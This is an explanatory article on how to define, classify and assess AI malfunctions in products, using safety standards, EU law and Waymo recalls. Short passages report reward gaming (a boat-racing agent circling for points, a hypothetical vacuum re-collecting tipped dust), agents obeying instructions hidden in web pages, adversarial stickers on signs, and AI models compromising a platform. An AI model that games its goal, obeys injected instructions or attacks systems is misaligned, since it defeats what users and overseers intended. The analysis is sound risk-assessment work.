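# Malfunctioning AI in products: how to define, detect and limit it, and how to include it in a product's risk assessment

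## How product risk is assessed, and what AI changes

Assessing a product's risk means finding out how the product could cause injury or damage, how likely that is, and whether the design has reduced the danger enough. The methods were first developed for mechanical and electrical goods, whose parts wear, crack and overheat. Many products now also contain artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of a learned model, which is software that learns its behaviour from example data. When such a model decides or influences what a physical or software product does, the assessor must also consider how the AI could malfunction. In the broad sense, an AI malfunctions when it does not perform as intended or falls below the performance its maker stated, though some laws and standards define the word more narrowly.

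### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, provides the basic vocabulary. The two main international standards bodies wrote it for their own committees. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with the probability that it occurs.

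Boiling water is the obvious hazard in an electric kettle, but it harms someone only if an event such as a spill occurs and a person within reach cannot get out of the way. In Guide 51, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same kettle carries a higher risk in a home with a toddler than in an office kitchen, although the hazard is the same.

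The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *ZWILLING J. A. Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles* (2026) describes two kettle models whose handles could loosen and come off, spilling the hot contents. Shops had sold about 113,440 of the kettles in the United States and nearly 44,000 in Canada. The company had received 163 reports of loose or separated handles, which is about one per 700 kettles if the reports cover only the United States, or one per 1,000 if they include Canada. Five reports described incidents, including one second-degree burn. One known burn in six years of sales is a low number, but a litre and a half of boiling water can injure someone badly, and risk depends on severity as well as frequency.

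### The assessment cycle

The assessor first defines the product's limits, meaning who will use it, for what purpose and under which conditions. A kettle, for example, is intended for boiling water indoors. Its users include older people with a weak grip, and children will be nearby even if they don't use it. The assessor then lists the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, including scalding, electric shock, and fire if the kettle boils dry. For each hazard, the assessor estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is, then judges whether the risk is tolerable. Official scoring methods for this step differ by product and country.

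If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it. ISO/IEC's guide puts inherently safe design first (a broad base that is hard to tip over), then guards and protective devices (a cut-out that stops the kettle boiling dry), and only then information for the user. The order matters because built-in properties tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and many owners never read the leaflet. The assessor then repeats the assessment, because a measure against one hazard can create another. For example, a tighter lid prevents spills but may let steam build up.

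The risk that remains after these steps is called residual risk. It is never zero. A kettle, for example, has to make water hot enough to scald someone. Under Guide 51, a product is safe when its residual risk is tolerable by the current values of society, which can change as better designs become affordable. The European Union's Machinery Regulation legally requires manufacturers to follow nearly the same sequence: determine the machine's limits, identify the hazards, estimate the risks, evaluate them, then eliminate or reduce them.

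### Random and systematic failures

To estimate the probability of a failure, the assessor needs to know how things fail, and engineers distinguish two ways. One is random failure, in which hardware fails at an unpredictable time. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, attributes such failures to physical faults like wear and tear. A manufacturer can't predict which thermostat will stick on a given day, but by testing enough of them it can measure how many stick per million hours.

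A systematic failure comes from the design, the manufacturing process, the code or the instructions, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. It goes away only when someone changes its cause, according to the definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on AI in safety functions. Typical causes are missing a requirement or choosing a capacitor with too low a voltage rating. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, describes the result as a weakness in all products of a particular type.

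Conventional software fails only in this way. Code does not wear out, and every copy is the same. If a programmable kettle's software mishandles the change to summer time, every kettle running it will make the same error on the same night. The chip that runs the code can fail at random, but that is a hardware failure. Industries have therefore treated hardware and software separately. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that in civil aviation, engineers give hardware a maximum permitted failure probability, while the guidelines for software deliberately avoid such numbers. Software developers must instead show that they followed a rigorous process for finding and correcting errors, and the process must be more rigorous when the possible consequences are more severe.

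*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a text on the main international standard for functional safety, argues that statistics have a place in software safety. A program that fails on a given input will always fail on it, but if that input occurs at random in use, the failures also occur at random and an engineer can count them. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects more strongly to applying hardware methods to AI, because techniques built for random breakdowns do not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. The two positions are partly compatible, since a count shows how often a failure occurs under given conditions of use, but someone still has to find the cause to remove it.

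### What a learned model changes

A programmer can write a rule for switching off a kettle, and a reviewer can read it. Nobody has managed to write adequate rules for recognising a person in a photograph, so developers collect many labelled examples and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Because the model's behaviour comes from these examples, it is likely to be wrong about an important case they leave out, and there is no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find.

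Learned components cause problems for checking methods that work through a list. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how product evaluations fail under the Common Criteria (an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products), contrasts them with cryptographic products. An evaluator can test a cryptographic product's supported settings one by one, but a learned component offers no such list, and people cannot specify its characteristic failures before discovering them.

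A learned model is also wrong some fraction of the time when nothing is broken. The sensor works, the chip works, the code runs as its authors wrote it, and the output is still incorrect. Pai gives this a precise form for a model that no longer learns once it is in use. Such a model always gives the same answer to the same input, so for each input x it is either always right or always wrong. Let w(x) be 1 where it is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let P(x) be the probability that x turns up in use. The probability of failure is then

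P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x),

the share of all the inputs it meets that it gets wrong. The model's errors are systematic, and yet they have a rate. Many chatbots complicate the picture further, because they choose their words partly by chance and can answer the same question well once and badly the next time.

The failure rate in the formula depends on both the model and the inputs it receives, and some inputs cause more errors than others. *Safety*, a chapter from a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, gives the example of a traffic-sign detector, which may fail to recognize a stop sign when the sign is slightly tilted, the light is poor, there is fog or the sensor has aged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera of a robot vacuum cleaner misses one object in 1,000 in daylight and one in 20 in dim rooms. If 90% of the objects appear in daylight, the overall miss rate is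 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 6 in 1,000, and some 85% of the misses happen in dim rooms. If the owner then reschedules the cleaning so that half the objects appear in dim light, the miss rate rises to about 26 in 1,000, more than four times as high, even though the model has not changed.

A miss does not necessarily lead to an injury. According to the textbook chapter, a model cannot be unsafe by itself. Danger arises when its output moves something or when a person acts on it. The split in Guide 51 still applies, so the risk also depends on whether someone is exposed and whether anything else prevents or limits the harm.

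The remaining difference is that a maker can change the behaviour of every unit overnight by sending out a new model, whereas kettles wear out one at a time over years. Ordinary software can also be updated this way, but a programmer who corrects a written rule can often trace which other cases the correction affects, while retraining alters weights that all the cases depend on. ISO/IEC's report on AI in safety functions warns that reinforcing a model with common observations can steer it away from rare but real ones, and that continuous improvement moves the product away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The European Union's machinery rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to assess foreseeable hazards from behaviour that evolves after sale, and control systems to keep a log of later safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

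### Operating limits, misuse and drift

Errors gather in particular conditions, so it matters which ones the maker has designed and tested the AI for. These conditions are the AI's operating limits. In driving, they are called the operational design domain. For example, a maker might allow an automated car to drive itself only on motorways in dry weather. Khlaaf proposes writing down such limits for AI systems in general, and argues that without them, general-purpose models have been nearly impossible to assess, because they have too many possible applications, each with its own risks. That argument dates from March 2023, but it applies at least as strongly to today's agents, which take on a wider variety of tasks.

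People also use products in ways the maker did not intend. When such use results from readily predictable human behaviour, it is called reasonably foreseeable misuse, and the assessor has to include it. A familiar example is a driver answering messages while a driver-assistance system steers, which counts even if the manual forbids it. The assessor has to predict the behaviour of all types of users, including children, older people and people with disabilities.

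Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs or surroundings that makes its performance differ from what the maker tested. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, lists changing seasons and degrading sensors as causes. A security camera tested in summer may do worse in December, when visitors arrive in the dark wearing hoods and scarves. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025), a paper by University of Hull researchers, treats the result as a new class of failure, called "reasoning failures", and notes that a mismatch between training data and operating data often triggers them.

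### Which products are concerned

Safety engineering has traditionally dealt with vehicles, industrial machinery and medical devices, where a wrong output can kill. The consumer market is broader, and this kind of analysis is less common there. *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, 2024), a review for the British product safety regulator, covers products including smart appliances, speakers, glasses, household robots and chatbots. The regulator's remit also extends to toys. Software agents, which make bookings, buy things or edit files for a user, belong on the list too.

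The Guide 51 definition of harm does not clearly cover all the harm that some of these products can cause. It covers an injury caused by a robot arm hitting someone. The same British review also counts damage to privacy, reputation and psychological well-being, which a chatbot can cause. Psychological injury can count as damage to health, but a leaked conversation or a ruined reputation has no obvious place in a table of injuries such as burns and fractures. The assessor therefore has to decide at the start whether such harms are in scope.

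### Where the usual cycle runs into difficulty

The risk assessment cycle assumes that somebody can state what a product's correct behaviour is, and that somebody can find out how often the product departs from it. Both assumptions are easy to overlook with a simple product such as a kettle.

Stating correct behaviour is hard even for a simple task. IET gives the example of the rule "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which doesn't cover a broken signal or a police officer waving traffic through. Conventional software can also be built to an incomplete rule, but an engineer can trace its behaviour back to the requirement and find the missing case. With a learned model, the connection between what the designers wanted and what the weights produce is much harder to trace. When a chatbot comforts a distressed user, even experts may disagree about what it should have said.

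The frequency of failures is hard to establish because it depends on the mix of conditions, which may be different in people's homes months later than it was in the test. IET considers it unlikely that testing alone can demonstrate the failure rates that functional safety standards require. Those standards were not written for learned models, and some prohibit AI. Replacements are being developed, but in April 2026 the volume of worked examples for ISO/IEC's planned specification on functional safety and AI systems was still a committee draft.

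The two problems also make each other worse. To measure an error rate, a tester has to mark each output as right or wrong, so any doubt about what the AI should have done makes the error rate uncertain too.

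## Deciding whether an AI malfunctioned or worked as designed

An assessor has to decide which of an AI's outputs are malfunctions before counting them, and the main standards and laws define malfunctions differently. For example, a car with automatic emergency braking might not brake for a pedestrian, even though the camera, chip and code all pass inspection and the maker documented that the detector finds 99% of pedestrians. Under the main safety standard for car electronics, the AI probably did not malfunction. Under a companion standard, the miss can still indicate a safety problem. The miss probably counts under draft European guidance, which lists misclassifications among its examples of incidents and malfunctions.

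Each definition compares what an AI-based product did with what it should have done. An AI-based product is one in which a learned model decides or influences what the product does. The intended purpose is the use the maker specifies in instructions, technical documents and sales material. The intended behaviour is what the maker wants the AI to do within that purpose, including any performance level the maker states.

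### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing describe a breakdown as a chain of events, usually in the terms that Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A fault is the cause, such as a cracked solder joint. It can produce an error, which is a wrong state or value inside the system, such as a corrupted camera image in the memory of a car's computer. A failure occurs if the error causes the system to stop delivering correct service, for example if the car doesn't brake. Many faults never cause a failure. The software may, for instance, discard the corrupted image and use the next one.

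In this chain, a learned model's errors and failures are easier to identify than its faults. When a detector labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, the wrong label is an error and the missing brake command is a failure, but the fault could be the model's weights, a lack of people in long coats among the training examples, or the decision to rely on a camera alone. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so the investigator has to choose which cause to call the fault. They also count it as a failure when a system follows a specification that describes its function inadequately. Car standards later split this broad idea of failure in two.

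### The car standards

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for car electronics, deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as a failure or unintended behaviour with respect to the design intent. In practice, the standard concerns hardware or software faults that make the car deviate from its design, and engineers who apply it assume the design itself is safe. Read alone, "unintended behaviour" could also include failing to detect a pedestrian even without such a fault.

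ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers cases in which that assumption fails. It addresses functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken but the specification or the achieved performance is not good enough for safety. One of its examples of a poor specification is an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete rule for following distance lets the car get too close to the vehicle in front. A sensor with too short a range is an example of poor performance.

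An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition activates it. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the perception system's limited accuracy, and the trigger is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. When a trigger activates an insufficiency inside one component, the result is an output insufficiency. This leads to hazardous behaviour if the car acts on it and no other component compensates. Harm occurs only if someone is in the way and no one regains control in time.

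The term "intended behaviour" also covers more in ISO 21448 than in everyday use. It means what the developer considers normal given the technology's inherent limits, so it can include a detector's known misses. ISO notes that drivers may expect something else. It also acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, which are built into a system and recur under the same conditions, but it keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures.

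ISO's later *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, addresses both insufficient performance and malfunctioning behaviour in AI. According to the scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, it covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, such as a trained model. An engineer who uses it can start work on the risk before deciding whether the AI was broken or inadequate.

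### Medical devices and the AI Act

Medical-device law relies more on what the maker has promised. The US rules on reporting device problems define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include all claims in the labelling. If the maker of a mole-checking app states in the instructions that it catches 95% of melanomas, regulators can hold the maker to that figure even if an internal document sets a lower target.

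The European Union's Medical Device Regulation uses the wider term "incident". Its definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, includes malfunctions, deterioration in performance, inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side-effects, and user errors caused by ergonomic features. If a nurse gives the wrong dose after misreading a cluttered screen, that can be an incident even if the AI calculated the dose correctly.

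The draft guidance concerns a different law, the EU AI Act. Article 73 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident, which the Act defines as "an incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death or certain other grave harms. The Act does not define "incident", and DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the definition's undefined and vague terms.

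The European Commission proposes that an AI system malfunctions when any of its functions does not perform as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. Both criteria apply to the intended purpose and to reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Commission's examples of incidents and malfunctions include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour.

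The draft is less clear about how malfunctions and incidents relate. It infers from the Act's wording that a malfunction is not an incident, then advises readers not to treat the distinction as strict. It also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The draft does not settle whether either term covers a product that injures someone by doing exactly what its documents describe. Such a product has met its stated performance and its behaviour was planned, though an investigator could still argue that nobody intended the injury.

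It is also unclear whether the guidance is final. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's consultation page has only the draft. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. An assessor should check for a newer version before relying on the draft's wording.

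The table compares how these definitions treat a single wrong output from an AI that meets its stated accuracy overall. The medical rows assume that the AI is a medical device.

| Definition | What it covers | One wrong output, stated accuracy met |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, error and failure | Any departure from correct service | A failure, if correct service includes this case |
| ISO 26262 | Departure from the design intent through a fault | Not a malfunction unless there was a fault |
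| ISO 21448 | Specification or performance not good enough for safety | A functional insufficiency, if it contributes to hazardous behaviour |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements | Covered, if it can cause unsafe behaviour of the vehicle |
| US medical-device rules | Missed specifications or label claims, or other failure to perform as intended | Open to argument |
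| EU medical-device rules | Malfunction, deterioration, confusing design, poor information, side-effects | Open to argument, but an incident if the information was inadequate |
| European Commission draft | A function not performing as intended, or documented performance missed | Probably a malfunction |

### A procedure in four questions

An assessor who has to classify an event can work through four questions in order.

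1. Was the use within the intended purpose, or was it reasonably foreseeable misuse?
2. Did the output breach the written specification?
3. Did the AI fall below its stated performance?
4. If neither, was the specification itself unsafe?

The first question determines which uses a maker must answer for. ISO 21448 counts mistakes and overconfidence as misuse, but not deliberate alterations or use intended to cause harm. It classes misuse as direct or indirect. Direct misuse can trigger the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver activates a highway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse or harder to prevent, as when the driver of a car that needs supervision falls asleep. If either kind is foreseeable, the assessor continues to the next question.

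The Commission's draft has a similar limit, but it also excludes harm due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors" by users. A maker could try to use that phrase against almost any user who made a mistake. But the word "unexpected" limits the exclusion, because a maker that has received many reports of drivers sleeping can hardly claim that another case was unexpected.

A product can leave its operating limits because its surroundings change, even if the user does nothing wrong. If fog descends on a car that the maker approved only for clear weather, the assessor should check what the maker specified for that situation, such as a warning followed by a controlled stop.

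For the second question, the assessor compares the output with the specification for that version of the product. If the output breaches the specification, the AI malfunctioned, and the assessor can start looking for the cause. The comparison requires a record of the input and output, especially for a chatbot that may answer differently the next time. It also requires a specification more precise than "gives helpful answers", which rules out few outputs.

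The third question is about a group of outputs. A claim of 99% accuracy does not specify which cases will be wrong, so the assessor needs many cases collected under the conditions to which the claim applies. The error rate also depends on the unit counted. A detector that misses 1% of images may miss far fewer than 1% of people, because a car photographs each person many times as it approaches. But successive images look alike, so a person missed in one is more likely to be missed in the next.

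The fourth question is needed because a product can meet its specification and still be dangerous. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) draws on safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work to argue that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A highly accurate facial recognition system can do grave harm if someone uses it to persecute people. Aviation can stay safe despite wrong weather predictions because new measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. The assessor therefore has to look at the whole product and its surroundings, and judge the remaining risk by what society accepts.

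If the specification or the performance it permits is unsafe, the AI has a functional insufficiency. Otherwise, the AI worked as designed, and any harm is part of the residual risk. "Operation outside intended behaviour" is a useful term that covers both malfunctions and functional insufficiencies. It is slightly imprecise, because an AI may do exactly what an unsafe specification requires, but not what a careful maker would have intended.

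An event is a malfunction if the product breaches its specification or falls short of its stated performance. The assessor should still check whether the specification was safe, because a repair only brings the product back to its specification.

### Five hard cases

The driver in the opening example was using the car as intended when it missed a pedestrian. If the specification requires the detector to find every pedestrian, the miss is a malfunction. Few makers would write such a requirement, so suppose the specification only requires it to find 99% of pedestrians. A detector with a 1% miss rate has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one pedestrian in 100. One miss is therefore almost no evidence that the detector performs below its specification.

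The remaining question is whether the specification itself is safe. In an invented example, the detector encounters 1,000 pedestrians and misses 10: 4 of 950 in daylight and 6 of 50 after dark. It meets the promised 99% detection rate but misses 12% of pedestrians at night. If the maker sells the car for night driving and neither a second sensor nor an attentive driver makes up for the misses, there is a functional insufficiency that the average obscures.

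**A chatbot's invented fact.** A shop's chatbot tells a customer that returns are free for 60 days, when the real limit is 30. This is a malfunction because the specification requires answers that match the shop's policy. In a narrow technical sense nothing broke, since a language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, generating words that fit the context.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify. If its maker states no accuracy figure and warns that answers can be wrong, an invented medicine dose may breach neither a specification nor a performance claim. The warning does not make the product safe, though. The specification is inadequate if the maker can foresee that people will ask about doses and the chatbot states invented answers as confidently as facts. Sales material that presents the chatbot as a reliable source of health advice is part of what the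 maker promised, so it would change the answer to the second or third question.

**A badly set goal.** Models that learn by trial and error to maximise a score can find ways to do so that defeat the score's purpose. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same few targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but scored higher on average than human players.

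A robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for every gram of dust it collects might learn to tip out its container and collect the dust again. Whether this breaches the specification depends on which document the assessor uses, because the robot does well against its training goal but badly against a product specification that requires clean floors. The product specification should take priority, since it describes what the customer is buying, and by that standard the robot malfunctions. If the maker wrote down only the dust target, the case is an insufficiency of specification. The third question gives false reassurance here, because a performance claim in grams of dust has the same flaw as the training goal.

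**Gradual drift.** In this invented example, a skin-checking app has a stated detection rate of 90% for suspicious moles. It detects 94% at launch, 92% after one year and 88% after two, as new phones process skin colours differently. The decline can't be seen in any single output. Under the Commission's draft, the AI clearly malfunctions once it falls below 90%. The EU medical-device definition includes deterioration in performance, so it can apply at 92%, while the app still meets its claim.

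A maker might reply that the 90% figure described only the tests before launch. If the documents do limit the claim to those tests, the app has not fallen short of its stated performance. The assessor then has to ask whether it was safe to sell a medical app without any commitment on how well it would work two years later. For most such apps the answer will be no, because makers can predict that new phone models will come out.

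An AI can malfunction because someone has manipulated its input. For example, someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and a car reads it as a speed limit sign. The driver did nothing wrong. If the car's specification requires it to recognise stop signs, this is a malfunction, even though an attacker caused it. Likewise, a software agent malfunctions if it follows instructions hidden in a web page when its specification requires it to obey only its user.

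The car standards, however, divide such cases partly by motive. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and leaves attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses to ISO/SAE 21434. But a child could put the same stickers in the same places for fun, and the camera would record the same image. A maker whose safety and security teams each investigate only their own cases may overlook the shared weakness. If the specification covers only clean signs, it is inadequate in both cases, because signs often collect stickers, dirt and graffiti.

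### Misalignment and "pure malfunction"

In policy reports about general-purpose AI, "malfunction" has a much broader meaning than in ISO 26262. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) grouped product functionality problems, bias and loss of control under "risks from malfunctions".

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide this broad category in two. Misalignment means that an AI system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended. A "pure malfunction" means that the system stops functioning as intended for some other reason. In their example, when users asked the older language models GPT-2 or GPT-3 about the odd string "SolidGoldMagicarp", the model could explain the word "distribute" instead, because the string was so rare that the model had never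 used it.

The division supports their argument about loss of control, which they say either kind of malfunction could trigger. They argue that even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, pure malfunctions would remain, and nobody could show in advance that none would occur. The division is useful to a product assessor because the two causes need different remedies. A filter that blocks a strange string doesn't correct a bad goal, so the vacuum cleaner that recycles dust needs a better goal.

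The distinction is less helpful for many ordinary products. A deployed pedestrian detector has no goals in any useful sense, so nearly all its errors would count as pure malfunctions, whether they came from a cracked lens or a gap in the training data. The definition also refers to a system that "ceases to function as intended", but the language models had never handled the strange string correctly. Their weakness existed from the start and needed only a trigger, so it is much closer to what ISO calls a performance insufficiency. Stix and colleagues do not try to separate these causes, and they include reliability problems in pure malfunction.

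### Who could have foreseen it

Dobbe also objects to the habit in this literature of calling harm from malfunctions unintended. The full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, warned that malfunctions can create serious risks even when users do not intend harm. Dobbe argues that this draws attention to users, who often cannot spot a malfunction, rather than to developers, who can foresee a type of malfunction once it is known. Calling the harm unintended risks shifting responsibility from the developers who could have prevented it to the users.

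Harm can be both unintended and foreseeable. A company that sells a ladder with a weak rung does not want anyone to fall, but it can foresee that someone might. Dobbe's objection is still a good one, because an incident record that says only "unintended" leaves out what the developer knew. A better record would state whether the developer had seen this type of error before and whether the user had a realistic chance of noticing it. An error can be foreseeable even if the developer could not have predicted the exact event. Nobody could be expected to guess the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", but since its discovery, developers have known that rare strings can produce bizarre answers and can test for them.

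*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a more basic criticism. It argues that debates about AI policy assumed deployed systems worked, when many did not work at all. Its categories of failure include attempts at impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and exaggerated claims. AI has since become far more capable, so the paper is not a guide to what current models can do. Some tasks remain impossible, however, because even a better model cannot find information that the data do not contain.

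A maker might claim that its camera can identify dishonest job applicants from their faces. If faces carry no reliable sign of dishonesty, every unit falls short of the claim from the first day. An engineer will find no change or broken part to explain the failure, and retraining won't help. The maker has to withdraw the claim, and probably the product.

### When the label matters

This classification may seem irrelevant, because risk depends on the severity and probability of harm, whatever engineers call the event. A pedestrian's injury is no less serious if the detector worked as designed. The wording of the standards partly supports this view. ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, but when ISO adapted the definition for ISO 21448, it replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

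This view is right for listing hazards and estimating the severity of an injury. An assessor who lists only malfunctions will leave out every danger that comes from the specification, so the list should start from how the product could harm people. The label becomes useful when the assessor looks for the cause. A worn connector fails at random, at a rate the maker can measure. A gap in the training data causes systematic failures, and their frequency depends on how often the triggering condition occurs on the road.

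The remedy also depends on whether the AI malfunctioned or worked as designed. A garage can replace a cracked lens, but if the detector was never good enough at night, replacing it with an identical one won't fix the problem. The maker has to improve the model, add a sensor, restrict the conditions of use or make the car hand control to the driver earlier. A garage that looks only for faults may find none and return an unsafe car to its owner.

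The wording can also determine legal duties. Under the AI Act, it affects whether a provider must report a harmful event and, in some cases, whether an AI component counts as high-risk. A&O Shearman explains that this classification can depend on whether the component's failure would endanger health or safety. Even a serious event may fall outside the reporting rules. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models compromised part of the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

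These legal consequences give makers a reason to promise less, since the maker writes the specification and states the performance, and a lower claim means that fewer failures count as malfunctions. A detector that finds 97% of pedestrians falls short of a 99% claim but meets a 95% claim, although it misses the same people in both cases. Competition and regulators may discourage very low claims, but the assessor should not rely on that. Whatever the maker claims, the assessor still has to ask whether a car that misses 3 pedestrians in 100 is safe enough to sell.

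## What has gone wrong in AI products on the market

To see how an AI-based product could fail, an assessor can start with past failures. Five of the six cases below involve cars from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Some of the most detailed public accounts concern Waymo because US rules require vehicle makers to file a report on each safety recall. The cases show several ways AI can go wrong, but they are not evidence that Waymo's cars fail more often than other AI products.

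### The school-bus recall

In the US, traffic has to wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo designed its cars to stop, but in autumn 2025 some of them slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the signals were still on.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars' software had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do next. As a result, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the school bus and moved it on to clear the way.

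Keeping out of a bus's way is a sensible rule, and according to Waymo it had not caused this behaviour before the update. The failure came from combining the old rule with the new predictions. A team that tested only whether the predictions had become more accurate could easily have missed it.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's monitoring recorded the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing school buses more often, and found the cause. Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, then declared a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

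*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened NHTSA's investigation on 17 October, gives media reports as the reason. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports 19 violations documented by Austin's school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The districts' total of 25 is about twice Waymo's number of citations. Both figures can be right, because a violation does not always lead to a citation and the counts may cover different periods.

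Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Waymo declined because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

It is still disputed whether Waymo's software correction was sufficient, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against the company, that the total number of incidents is hidden, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

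Both sides' evidence is weaker than it looks. A car can pass a bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known case. NHTSA's "majority" is hard to interpret because the period before the correction was much shorter than the period after it. The installation ended eight weeks after the first known event, and the new inquiry opened almost a year later. If, to use invented numbers, there were 10 incidents in those eight weeks and 20 in the next 36 weeks of school, two-thirds would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen from 1.25 to about 0.56. Still, a correction that removed the cause completely should have lowered the rate further, unless the later incidents had a different cause.

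### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one later incident followed a different course. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

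The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car had stopped and referred the question to a human assistant, which is roughly what a safety engineer would want from a machine in an uncertain situation. The assistant, who was supposed to catch the AI's errors, gave the wrong answer, and the car had no effective check on it. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant got it wrong, so nobody can yet say whether the remedy is better training, a better camera view or a rule that keeps the car waiting whatever the assistant says.

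Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. That doesn't make the Waymo's behaviour acceptable, but it shows why we can't judge whether driverless cars are worse than human drivers from the number of violations alone.

### Flooded lanes and closed freeways

Waymo filed another recall on 6 May 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop. It could then drive into standing water and lose control.

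A final correction was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. In the meantime, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, and every affected vehicle had these changes by 20 April. Tighter limits reduce the number of floods the cars encounter, but they depend on someone knowing that a flood is likely, so they would not help much if a water main burst on a dry day.

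A separate recall in 2026 concerned software that, according to NHTSA, could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo plans to make the software detect when the car is in a construction zone and avoid entering one. This suggests the software did not recognise such zones reliably enough, whereas in the flood case recognition was not the main problem. Waymo again narrowed the operating limits first, restricting freeway driving until the new software was ready.

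The two temporary measures were quick because the company could keep its cars away from the conditions before its engineers knew how to handle them. The measures also made the service less useful. A maker that sells to private owners may find the same step harder, since its customers would lose functions they had paid for.

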